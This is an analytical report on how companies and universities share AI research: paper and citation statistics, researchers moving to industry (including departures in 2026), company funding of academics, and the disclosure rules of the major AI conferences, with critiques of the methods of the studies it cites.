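The share of papers with a company author seems to have fallen at the leading conferences since a peak between 2018 and 2021. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five of these conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They found that the share had dropped noticeably from its peak by 2024, but was still higher than in 2014.

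Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in joint papers at two of the same conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They took affiliations directly from 20,549 papers, because the usual databases omit many conference papers, and sorted the doubtful cases by hand. The share of joint papers rose from about 2018 to 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Many of the firms were not American. The most frequent corporate partners were Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and the Chinese company Alibaba, and eight of the ten most frequent university partners were in China.

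Companies' share of papers can fall even when they publish more. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied accepted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a company that doubled its output over that period would still have a smaller share. The fall may also reflect companies leaving more of their work unpublished.

### How often universities and companies write together

Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether joint papers are as common as they would be if people chose co-authors without regard to employer. Let *a* be the share of all authors who work at universities and *c* the share who work at companies, so that *a* + *c* = 1. The chance that all *k* authors of a paper come from universities is *a*ᵏ, and the chance that all come from companies is *c*ᵏ. In every other case the paper is joint, which gives:

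expected joint share = 1 − *a*ᵏ − *c*ᵏ

They average this over all the papers in a month, using each paper's number of authors. Their collaboration index is the observed joint share divided by the expected share, so a score of 1 means the employer makes no difference.

For example, suppose 70% of authors work at universities, 30% work at companies and every paper has five authors. The expected share of joint papers is 1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵, or about 83%. If the actual share is 25%, the index is 0.25 ÷ 0.83, or 0.30.

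The real index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, and between 0.33 and 0.47 after Maganur and Kejriwal shared out the unknown papers. Apart from the incomplete final month, it showed no lasting rise or fall over the five years. They conclude that something is suppressing collaboration, and suggest that the cause may be the gap in computing power.

The index doesn't support a claim that strong. Researchers mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so almost any two groups of institutions would score well below 1. A low score for French and German universities, for example, would hardly prove that anything was keeping them apart. Comparing AI with similar fields would be more informative, and *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that did this. It covered 1990 to 2014 and found joint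 papers surprisingly rare in AI compared with other areas of computer science. That was long before anyone needed thousands of chips, so computing power can't be the whole explanation.

The index also depends on a guess, because Maganur and Kejriwal assumed that half of each joint paper's authors came from companies instead of counting them. If the true share is nearer one in five, companies employ fewer authors than the calculation assumes, so chance alone would produce fewer joint papers. By their counts, *c* would then be about 0.18, the expected joint share in the example would fall to 63%, and the index would rise from 0.30 to 0.40.

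### Whose papers attract citations

A company could write few papers and still have a lot of influence if those papers were widely read. Liang and colleagues tested this with AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020, which they sorted by whether the team was all-university, all-company or joint.

Papers from 2015 by all-company teams were 74% more likely than those by all-university teams to be among the most-cited 10% over the next five years. All-company teams also produced 25 of the 2022 models on a list of notable language and vision models, while all-university teams produced two. The list favours companies with products, because a model could qualify through wide use as well as performance.

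Liang and colleagues also measured "disruption" on an index from −1 to 1. A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, as though it had made that work obsolete, and −1 if they always cite both. Company papers scored 42% higher on average, perhaps because companies introduced many of the network designs that replaced older ones.

University papers scored higher than company papers on a measure of novelty that rewards citing journals and conferences rarely cited together. In 2020 their median score was 2.8 times as high. One high-scoring paper used neural networks and Bayesian statistics to interpret chest X-rays, so its references came from fields that are seldom combined. The measure captures only one kind of originality, so a paper introducing a completely new network design would score as conventional if it cited only the usual machine-learning conferences.

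Joint teams received the most citations, but their novelty scores fell between those of the other two groups. Academics who write with companies therefore seem to gain readers without passing on their preference for unusual combinations.

Companies vary widely around these averages. For language research, Abdalla and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the number of years since publication. The median for Meta's papers was 8.0 citations a year, compared with 4.5 for Google's parent company, 2.8 for Microsoft and 1.6 for IBM. Stanford (3.2) and Carnegie Mellon (2.1) fell within this range. Meta started publishing in this field only in 2008, so a larger share of its papers come from years when there were many more researchers to cite them.

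Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence against a general bias towards company work. They collected 17,783 papers from the three main language conferences between 2000 and 2022. Companies accounted for 19.8% of the affiliations on these papers and 18.3% of the affiliations on the works they cited, so the papers cited companies about as much as expected. This fits poorly with Aitken and colleagues' estimate that language researchers cite company work at least three times as often as expected. But Aitken and colleagues looked only at the works that mattered most to each paper, such as the model it used, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted every reference. Some of those references also dated from a time when companies published less. The two results could both be true if researchers favour company work when choosing what to build on, but not in their citations overall.

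### How much of the difference is selection

Company papers might attract more citations because companies provide resources such as computing power or data. The reason might also be that companies hire successful people, choose popular topics and submit only their best results. In that case, the same people might have done just as well at a university.

Liang and colleagues split the authors into a junior and a senior group. The typical junior author on an all-company paper had first published 5.4 years earlier and had an h-index of 5.4 (an h-index of 5 means five papers with at least five citations each), compared with 3.4 years and 3.2 on all-university papers. In other words, universities publish the work of people who are still learning to do research, while companies mostly hire them afterwards. The senior authors were about equally distinguished on both kinds of paper.

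To separate these effects, Liang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 149,000 papers, adjusting for team size, seniority, earlier citations, year and field. Before these adjustments, all-company papers had about 30% more citations than all-university papers after three years; afterwards, they had about 20% more. For joint papers, the lead over university papers shrank from about 63% to 39%. These percentages assume that the study used natural logarithms. On the logarithmic scale, the factors it measured explain roughly a third of the citation advantage. The novelty gap between universities and companies shrank by only about a fifth.

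Some of what remains is probably selection too, since the model adjusted for field using only five broad categories, such as robotics and natural language processing. A study of pre-trained language models was in the same category as a study of Finnish verb endings. Differences between the fields were very large, and on the novelty measure the gap between robotics and language research was more than twice the gap between universities and companies. If topics within a field vary as much as the fields themselves do, a company could get more citations and lower novelty scores just by working on popular topics.

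The model also could not adjust for papers that nobody submitted. Doctoral students need publications and will usually submit a modest result, while a company researcher with a similar result may be told to work on the product instead. If companies submit only their strongest work, their average will be higher even if their research as a whole is no better.

Academic papers usually list the person who did most of the work first and the senior researcher last. Joint papers with company researchers in both positions resembled company papers, with many citations and low novelty. Those with university researchers in both positions had fewer citations and were more novel. This suggests that the project leaders' choice of topic and approach matters a good deal, since a company's computing power should help a joint project whoever leads it. However, a company may also save its best resources for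 projects that its own staff lead.

Liang and colleagues did not follow the same people as they moved between universities and companies, which they list as a limitation of their study. They found that company teams cite other company teams more than one would expect, so part of the companies' lead comes from citing one another rather than from influence across the whole field.

Still, selection can't easily explain the whole citation advantage. Liang and colleagues cite a study of Italian science as a whole, in which papers by companies alone had less impact than papers by universities alone. Italian companies also choose what to publish, so if selection were enough to produce a citation advantage, they should have had one too. Something about AI favours company papers, and access to large-scale computing is the obvious candidate.

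### Papers and attention after 2020

Liang and colleagues' data stop in 2020, and few people would have predicted from them that companies would later produce fewer of the most-cited papers on their own. By Stanford HAI's count, companies alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications in 2022 and six in 2024. Companies contributed to more than six of the 2024 papers, because Google contributed to seven, at least one of which must have been written with another sector. Citations to recent papers are also still accumulating. But a drop from 19 to six is large, and universities produced more of the top 100 than any other sector in every year from 2021 to 2024.

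Until about 2020, companies wrote a growing share of the papers, and their papers attracted more citations on average than university papers. Since then, their share has stayed flat among preprints and fallen at the leading conferences, and fewer of the most-cited papers come from companies alone.

Counts of papers and authors understate companies' influence on AI research, so they don't show that it has fallen since 2020. Companies built more than nine in ten of the notable models of 2025, and when a university researcher spends a year testing one of those models and publishes the results, the paper is added to the universities' total. The counts miss more of this influence as companies release models without publishing the research behind them.

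## Who leaves universities for companies, and what becomes of their research?

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) tracked the careers of some 60,700 AI researchers through the affiliations listed on their papers. By that measure, about 90% had only ever worked in academia, and another 8% had moved from academia to industry. Any count based on papers misses the move when a researcher joins a company and stops publishing.

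In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found that 68% of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. They linked publications to US Census Bureau employment data on 42,000 AI researchers, which let them follow even people who had stopped publishing.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

The job records run from 2001 to 2021. Akcigit and colleagues call someone an AI researcher if they have published more papers in AI or a neighbouring subject, such as data science or mathematical optimisation, than in any other field. People qualify from their first paper onwards, so someone who wrote one machine learning paper as a student and has worked as an ordinary programmer ever since still counts as an AI researcher in industry.

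The study's definition of industry is equally broad. It covers every employer except colleges, universities and business schools, so it includes hospitals and nonprofits such as Ai2. The 68% figure is therefore too high as an estimate of the share of AI researchers who do research inside companies. The rise since 2001 is more informative because the definitions stayed the same, although former students accumulate in industry over time.

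The number of AI researchers working in universities roughly tripled, from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020. Over the same period, the number in industry grew from about 3,500 to 22,500.

Industry's share of AI papers rose from 27% to 32%, a much smaller increase than in its share of researchers. These figures imply that in 2001 the average researcher in industry wrote about 40% as many papers as the average researcher in a university, and by the end of the period only about 22% as many. This helps explain how universities still write most of the papers when most researchers work elsewhere.

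### Pay and the people who leave

Among the top 1% of earners, annual pay in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while pay in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. The gap grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million. These figures exclude unexercised stock options and predate the release of ChatGPT. Since then, Meta has reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier published on Schneier on Security.

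Most people in the data earned far less than that. Between 2011 and 2021, men earned about $158,000 on average in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned about $113,000 and $77,000. The university averages include doctoral students, so a typical professor probably had less to gain from leaving than the difference between these averages.

The share of university researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Researchers under 40 left more often, at a yearly rate of 4.4% in 2010 and 6.6% in 2021. At the 2021 rate, a university would lose 29% of a group of young researchers within five years.

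Akcigit and colleagues also report that young leavers turned towards large, established firms after 2017. Their yearly rate of moving to firms with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. The researchers attribute the shift to the transformer, introduced in 2017, which they say favoured companies with a lot of data and computing power. But Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so part of the shift may come from Google changing category. That change can't explain the whole shift, because moves to the other firms would then have fallen. Meta, founded in 2004, was still too young to count as established when the data ended.

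AI researchers in industry also became younger and less likely to be American-born, and more of them came from China and India. Women's share of AI researchers rose from 19% to 23% in industry and from 16% to 29% in universities.

### What happens to their papers

People who change jobs differ from people who stay, and moving itself is disruptive, so Akcigit and colleagues compared two groups of movers. One group left a university for industry between 2004 and 2018, and the other moved to another university. The researchers matched them by age, field and year, and measured how much each group's output changed between the years before the move and the third year after it. The estimated effect of moving to industry is the difference between the two changes.

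The estimate is therefore relative to people who changed universities. If they wrote 20% more papers after moving, while people who joined companies wrote 58% fewer, the company movers would be producing 35% (0.42 ÷ 1.2) of what the comparison predicts, a fall of 65%.

The study found that researchers who left universities for companies published 65% fewer papers. They had been writing about 2.1 papers a year, so each published about 1.4 fewer a year. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell from 65% to 35%. The drop in papers grew from 25% in the year of the move to 49% a year later, probably because work begun at the university was still coming out.

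The leavers' patents rose by 530% from an average of only 0.06 a year, so each leaver gained about a third of a patent a year. This estimate is very imprecise, and the new rate could be anywhere from about twice to 18 times the old one. The leavers' earnings rose 63% more than those of people who changed universities.

The best evidence that the company job caused the fall in papers is that the two groups' output had moved in parallel beforehand, so the leavers hadn't already begun to give up publishing. But the groups differed considerably in other ways. The people who changed universities had been writing 3.4 papers a year, compared with the leavers' 2.1, and the leavers had been earning about 37% less. Many leavers were probably doctoral students or postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a PhD), while more of the people who changed universities had established posts.

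People also choose where they work, and a postdoc who is tired of writing papers may take a company job for that reason and would have published less anywhere. Past output doesn't show this if the person's interest faded only around the time of the move. The study also covers only leavers who stayed in industry for about four years or more, so it excludes anyone who soon came back and may have kept publishing. The company job probably accounts for much of the fall, since companies reward products and some restrict publication, but these data don't show how much.

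Researchers who publish fewer papers after joining a company may be doing just as much research but keeping it inside the company, where it benefits the company more than everyone else. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), whose work Akcigit and colleagues cite, found that the papers these researchers did write became less novel. Liang and colleagues also found company papers less novel than university papers, but they did not follow individuals from one to the other.

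### Do companies take the best people?

Sanders and Schneier quote an estimate by Jurowetzki and colleagues that a highly cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times as likely to leave for industry within a year as a ten-year veteran with average citations. The estimate comes from a model based on nearly seven million papers.

The comparison is between two extremes and combines the effects of youth and citations. A ratio of 100 is also possible only if fewer than 1% of the veterans leave each year, so it does not imply that most young stars leave.

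*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* likewise found that people who moved to industry had more papers and more citations than those who stayed, and suggested that companies were "cherry picking". In the Census data, by contrast, the leavers had written fewer papers than the people who changed universities. Both findings can be true, because a study that relies on papers can identify a mover only if that person publishes again after the move. It misses the people who left and stopped publishing, who were probably less prolific to begin with. Companies do seem to compete hard for star researchers, who are a small part of the whole group of leavers.

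Professors are a small share of the AI researchers who leave universities. According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded start-ups. Census figures imply that well over a thousand AI researchers left American universities over the same years, though they use a broader definition of AI. Most of these researchers must have been students, postdocs and other staff.

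### Where new PhDs go

The Census study's 68% figure covers everyone, of any age, who had published mainly in AI and was working in 2019. Surveys of new graduates record only where one year's PhDs go first, so their results change much faster when the job market does.

In 2011, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went to companies and 41.6% to universities. By 2022, 70.7% went to companies and 20% to universities. These figures are from the AI Index, as quoted in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* ("AI has sped up science and is also hollowing out universities"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

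*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an earlier edition of Stanford's survey, suggests that companies were hiring from a growing supply of PhDs rather than taking people whom universities would otherwise have had. Between 2010 and 2019, the academic share of new North American AI PhDs fell from 42.1% to 23.7%, but the number taking academic jobs stayed roughly level. If that number had stayed exactly level, the total number of PhDs would have grown by 78%, and the number going to companies by about 160%.

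That was still a missed chance if universities wanted to expand but couldn't recruit. But these figures can't show whether posts went unfilled because candidates preferred companies, or whether universities never created the posts.

### The departures of 2026

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, and minutes later announced a move to OpenAI's safety division. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) describes the move as part of a wider trend of companies recruiting from philosophy, economics and public policy as well as computer science. Since May, Anthropic had hired the economists Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia, and Google had hired Alexander Imas of Chicago.

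Computer scientists were leaving too. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. The Information reported these moves, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to 爱范儿, a rough count by The Atlantic found more than 80 current or former professors at four AI companies. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University joked that "I'm joining Anthropic" had become an academic meme.

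Computing power is the most common reason given for leaving universities for companies. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist who stayed at Berkeley, says that anyone with access to a company's machines would find it very hard to come back and do research with poorly equipped graduate students. When Anca Dragan, another Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind, she cited the data, computing power and budget needed for research on frontier safety. Economists who join AI companies get data that no university has, such as records of how people use Claude or Gemini.

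These explanations are hard to weigh, because a professor who leaves for both money and computing power has an obvious reason to mention the computing power first, and the same offer includes both. Researchers do care about things besides pay, though. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which industry research jobs that allowed publication attracted people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbade it.

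A company can redirect the resources it supplies for research. Tenured professors have far fewer chips but can usually stay on a problem for decades. Google has reassigned most of the AlphaFold paper's original authors within the past year, according to a Financial Times report cited by 爱范儿. Nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors of that Nobel Prize-winning work on protein structures have left the company. John Jumper worked for a time on a team improving AI's ability to write code and later joined Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google's AI work for science, says the science team has broadened its work without changing direction.

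### Teaching and doctoral students

A doctoral student may depend on one professor for five years for technical advice, money and introductions. When that professor leaves, the student has to find another supervisor who knows the subject or finish with one who is busy elsewhere. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed the open model Marin 32B. When Koyejo joined Meta, it was unclear whether Koyejo would still teach at Stanford.

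Gofman and Jin compared students from universities that had lost AI professors with students from other universities. Those from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the professors who left had tenure, came from top universities or specialised in deep learning, the kind of neural network research that grew rapidly after AlexNet. Gofman and Jin found little sign that the result was explained by problems such as a university's general decline, which might drive away both professors and ambitious students. They think it more likely that students learned less about AI.

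Start-ups are an odd measure of harm if the worry is commercial influence. The study shows that losing professors can damage the supply of company founders, but not how it affects the supply of academic scientists. Still, if departures leave students knowing less about AI, those who wanted academic careers would probably suffer too.

Departures also threaten projects that need a stable group for years. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and so has an interest in the matter, points to Berkeley laboratories that ran on five-year horizons. They produced Spark and Ray, two widely used tools for spreading computations over many machines. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, fears that losing academics to companies with closed models will weaken the West's ability to compete with China on open models.

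The prospect of a company job can affect research before anyone leaves. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on Casper's former floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic. Casper thinks this can narrow what people study and recommend. Zingales describes the same mechanism among regulators, who may avoid offending the firms that could employ them next. However, Casper's remark is one person's impression, and showing that the mechanism operates in AI would require evidence on what those researchers chose to study.

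### The supply of independent experts

A good specialist can move to a company without much harm to the field if ten others can do the same work. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who now runs an organisation studying AI's effect on workers, says the economics of AI has fewer potential replacements. Few people both know the technology well and have the public's trust. Lawmakers are waiting for better evidence on jobs, and some of the people best able to provide it now work for companies whose products might destroy those jobs.

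All three economists who left for Google or Anthropic had published work on the possible economic benefits of very advanced AI. That fits Bak-Coleman and colleagues' idea of industrial selection, but it fits equally well with companies looking for people who had thought about very advanced AI. Jones also joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI while on leave at Anthropic. Anthropic says Jones serves on it as an independent expert, though not everyone will accept that description because the company pays Jones.

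Safety research is also moving out of universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do this work instead. A researcher who leaves a university for one of these nonprofits stops teaching but remains outside the companies.

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas make the case for staying in universities in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026). They argue that knowledge of AI is a form of power and that it is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Company staff use models months ahead of anything the public can see. They report that the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. As more professors and students join the companies, society risks losing the expertise it needs to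 govern what the companies build.

But the first half of this argument is also a strong reason to leave a university. Someone who stays at Stanford studies each model months late. Researchers who want to know what the newest model can do need early access to it, but a delay of a few months makes little difference to a study of liability law or of unemployment over five years.

Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI before leaving in May 2026, told Tiku that a company's records of chatbot conversations can't show whether a worker is about to lose a job, but watching an employer redesign the whole workflow can. An academic can do that without joining an AI company, which gives some support to those who stay at universities. Independence may reduce their political influence, though. Casper has vowed never to work for a large technology company, after a friend on Capitol Hill said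 that lawmakers prefer experts with some tie to the industry.

The companies reply that their new recruits will give the public more information. Jack Clark of Anthropic says the company's research produces better data for the world even when the findings are bad news about AI. Kinder expects the economists to press for the release of more data, and credits Anthropic with sharing a good deal already. This could well be a net gain if the recruits are free to say what they find, but Kinder worries that they may not be.

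### Leave, second jobs and the way back

Tsimerman and the three economists are all on leave, so their universities have not formally lost them. In principle, everyone could gain from this, because a professor could spend two years learning how frontier models work, then return and teach it to students who could never have seen it for themselves.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also often let established academics keep a part-time university post before ChatGPT's release, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). These academics continued to teach and train doctoral students. In the Census data, the share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true share is higher, because the records leave out consulting fees. These arrangements keep academics teaching, but they also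 mean that some academics whom the public takes for outsiders are company employees.

Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the people who left for industry were still there five years later. Some of the others returned to universities, which is probably one reason company methods spread there so quickly. But most of the people they counted left before the recent jump in pay and computing power. Gonzalez expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there.

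Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, went on leave to Anthropic and then decided to give up his university post, as Leiter Reports announced in *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (March 2026). Universities are trying to replace such people. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes fast-growing demand for the handful of philosophers who specialise in AI, in what may be the bleakest job market humanities scholars have ever faced.

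## How much company money reaches university researchers, and do they disclose it?

In a survey of people who published at ACL's 2022 conference, about two-thirds of the professors with funding information online had received company money at some point. But only 9% of that year's papers at ten leading AI conferences acknowledged company funding. Both figures can be right, because a professor may accept one award from Google and write many papers that it didn't fund. Readers therefore can't tell from acknowledgements alone who has taken company money.

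### How the money arrives

Company support can reach researchers in many forms. The examples in NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*, its guidance on what authors should declare, include grants, stipends, donated graphics processors, cloud computing, sabbaticals, part-time jobs, lecture fees, seats on advisory boards and travel.

Grants and research awards usually support a professor's laboratory. Computing credits do too, but researchers can spend them only with the company that issued them. Fellowships support doctoral students directly. Companies also employ students as interns for a few months, which may give the students access to machines their university lacks and lets the company judge whether to hire them. Consulting fees and part-time posts pay professors personally, so a professor who falls out with the company loses income as well as research money.

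When a company endows a centre or a chair, the money goes to the university and may benefit people who never asked for it. Abdalla and colleagues point out that researchers with no company funding of their own may still feel pressure if a company funds their department. That funding is unlikely to appear in their CVs or acknowledgements.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, draw on earlier studies of collaboration to list several reasons companies pay university researchers: access to public funding, public trust and a supply of future employees. Academics get data, equipment and a better chance that someone will use their work. A company could want these benefits without caring what a particular study concludes. For example, it could support doctoral students just to recruit them.

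Officially, conference sponsorship is also largely about recruitment. ACL lets sponsors request a list of participants with their email addresses and employers, and a separate list of people who want to talk about jobs. Attendees choose whether to appear on either. Sponsors pay into a general fund and may also support a particular workshop or a cause such as diversity. The rules give them no say over which papers are accepted, who speaks, who sits on the committees or who wins the prizes, but organisers may still worry about whether sponsors will return next year.

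### What researchers' CVs show

Abdalla and colleagues got closer to the total amount of contact with their hand search of ACL 2022 authors, because they also checked these people's CVs and websites for company support. They began with 701 people, one for each paper. Nine people asked to be left out and the team could not reach another 11, which left 681. Among those with the relevant information online, company money was very common:

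| Share with company support | US | China | Europe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty who had received a company grant or award | 72% | 69% | 38% | 66% |
| Students who had held a company scholarship or internship | 81% | 75% | 65% | 74% |

The student and faculty rows measure different things. A student who spent one summer at Google counts as supported, but a professor who did so as a student doesn't, unless a grant or award followed. This may account for some of the large gap between European students and faculty, though Abdalla and colleagues suggest that younger Europeans may be more open to company money or more dependent on it.

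Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave 18% of the grants and awards that the team found, IBM 11%, Microsoft 8% and Amazon 7%. So professors who lose one company's support can seek it from others, although most of the obvious alternatives also sell AI.

The survey team could only count what people had put online. If a professor's website listed no grants, the team recorded "unknown" rather than "no", because few senior professors have never won a grant. The percentages leave these people out, so they could be too high or too low. Suppose the team had looked up 100 professors and found funding information for 60, of whom 40 had taken company money. The reported share would be 67%, but the true share could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the others had taken any, to 80%, if all of them had.

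The 66% figure could be too high or too low. Professors proud of a Google award may be more likely to list their grants, while others with many company ties may prefer not to publish a CV. The sampling also favoured prolific researchers, since someone with five papers at the conference had five chances of being selected. If prolific professors win more awards, 66% is too high for the typical professor in the field.

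To check the labels, another member of the team looked up 20 of the authors again. The two sets of labels agreed 85% of the time on whether someone had a company grant, but only 54% of the time on exactly which companies had given one. For internships, the rates were 71% and 43%. The check on grants must have covered fewer than 20 people, most likely 13, because no share of 20 people rounds to 54%. With so few people, the true rate of agreement on whether someone had a grant could be from about 55% to 98%.

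Most disagreements arose because one person found an entry and the other wrote "unknown". These mistakes would usually remove someone from the percentages rather than turn a yes into a no. The headline figures are therefore probably more reliable than the breakdown by company, but they are still rough estimates from a single conference.

### What authors acknowledge

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at papers instead of people. They used Scopus, a commercial database that records the funders named in acknowledgements, and classified a funder as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

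They suggest the fall may reflect companies' growing preference for publishing on their own websites. That would explain a drop in papers by company staff better than a drop in university papers that thank a company. As with papers by company staff, the share may also have fallen simply because the conferences were growing.

Most of the analysis covers 49,811 papers from 2018 to 2022, which fall into three groups:

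| | Company funding | Public or non-profit funding | No funding recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| h-index of the group | 570 | 893 | 380 |
| "Highly cited" share | 12% | 4% | 2% |

The last row is the least reliable result, though it looks the most dramatic. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, so each group had a different threshold for counting a paper as highly cited. A company-funded paper needed about 570 citations, a publicly funded one 893 and an unfunded one 380.

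This method also favours small groups. Ten papers with 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 citation have an h-index of 5, so half of them count as highly cited. Two such groups combined have an h-index of only 7, so the share falls to 35% of the 20 papers, even though their quality hasn't changed. The publicly funded group was five times as large as the company-funded one, so part of the gap between 4% and 12% comes from the difference in size.

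The median citation count, which avoids this problem, was about twice as high for company-funded papers as for publicly funded ones, and more than eight times as high as for papers with no recorded funding. But these comparisons don't adjust for other factors, and companies may give awards to researchers who are already successful or who work on popular topics. Funding also explains very little of the variation in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report 13.3%, but they appear to have taken this directly from a correlation of 0.133. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives 1.8%.

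The "no funding" group is mixed, too. It probably includes many papers by staff at Google or Meta, who have little reason to list their employer as a funder, as well as papers by students without a grant.

### Are company-funded papers more insular?

According to the paper's title, company-funded work is also more insular and more biased towards recent research. Both effects are small.

Gnewuch and Ruas measured insularity by taking the share of company-funded papers' references that went to other company-funded papers and subtracting the average share across all three groups. The result was 2 percentage points. For example, company-funded papers would score 2 if they devoted 15% of their references to company-funded work and the other two groups each devoted 12%, making the average 13%. The gap between company-funded papers and the others is larger, at 3 points, because the average includes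 the company-funded group.

By the same measure, publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own groups even more strongly than company-funded papers did, so it is misleading to call only company-funded research "insular". The references in company-funded research were slightly more concentrated, with 77% going to the ten fields it cited most, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones.

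The work cited in company-funded papers was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years in publicly funded papers, a difference of about seven weeks. The work cited in unfunded papers was about three months older than in company-funded ones. With so many papers, even differences this small are unlikely to be due to chance, but it is hard to believe that seven weeks matters to the direction of a field.

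The data also leave out NeurIPS, because Scopus did not have it, and don't include funding amounts. One person classified the main funders by hand. The records end in 2022, so they can't show how company funding changed after ChatGPT's release.

### Why both figures can be right

Suppose every paper has one professor among its authors, and 66% of professors have received company money. If each of those professors acknowledges a company on one paper in seven, company funding will appear on about 9% of papers. That rate is plausible for a professor who won a single award that supported one student for a year or two.

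The survey also covered whole careers, while an acknowledgement normally covers only support for the work in question. A professor who won a Microsoft prize in 2014, for example, has no obvious reason to mention it in a later paper. Some authors also forget to acknowledge support, as Gnewuch and Ruas note.

The share of papers is much larger when it is based on authors' financial ties instead of acknowledgements. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, an earlier paper cited by Gnewuch and Ruas, found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies. Although this figure counts papers, it is much closer to the 66% for professors than to the 9% for papers.

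The difference matters for the claim that universities depend on companies. The two-thirds of professors who have taken company money include people who won one small award and would hardly have missed it, so that figure does not by itself show dependence. Public and non-profit funders appear in the acknowledgements of five times as many papers as companies do. This suggests that most academic work at these conferences does not depend on company grants, though it could still depend on company models or unacknowledged company computing. Neither study measured how much of each laboratory's budget comes from companies, which we would need to know to settle the question.

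### What conferences ask authors to disclose

Bosten and Kleinberg use a definition of conflict of interest from professional ethics. Someone has a conflict if they must exercise judgement on another's behalf and have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable, even if they never act on that interest. Bosten and Kleinberg count any paper with a company-affiliated author as having a conflict. By that measure, 27.65% of 58,687 language papers from 2000 to 2024 had one, as did more than a third of those from 2024.

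This is a rather harsh way to describe a Google employee whose affiliation appears on the paper's first page. The harder cases are professors who list only their university but also consult for Google, or whose students Google pays. Readers learn about these ties only if someone discloses them, and the four main conferences have very different disclosure rules.

NeurIPS asks for the most disclosure. Under its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors must list in the final version of an accepted paper any outside support for the work, including hardware and cloud computing, from the 36 months before submission. They must also list financial relationships of any size from the same period that people might think influenced what they wrote, even if the money did not support the paper. NeurIPS asked for much the same information in 2020.

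ICML's 2026 rules, *Peer-review Ethics*, require authors to disclose financial conflicts when they submit a paper, such as company funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's own product. The programme chairs and an integrity chair see these disclosures, but reviewers normally don't. The final version must also include a brief statement of relevant conflicts and sources of financial support. The 2025 rules, in ICML's *Publication Ethics*, explicitly required authors to name all sources of financial support, so the new wording may let them leave some out.

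*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires authors to disclose relevant affiliations and relationships at submission, but ACL keeps these disclosures confidential. Authors may name their funders in the acknowledgements, but the policy does not require a public statement of conflicts. In February 2025, Bosten and Kleinberg complained that authors must declare conflicts in academic journals but not at ACL's conferences, and suggested adding a simple statement or a checkbox to the submission form. ACL has revised its policy several times since then, most recently in September 2025, but readers still cannot see the disclosures.

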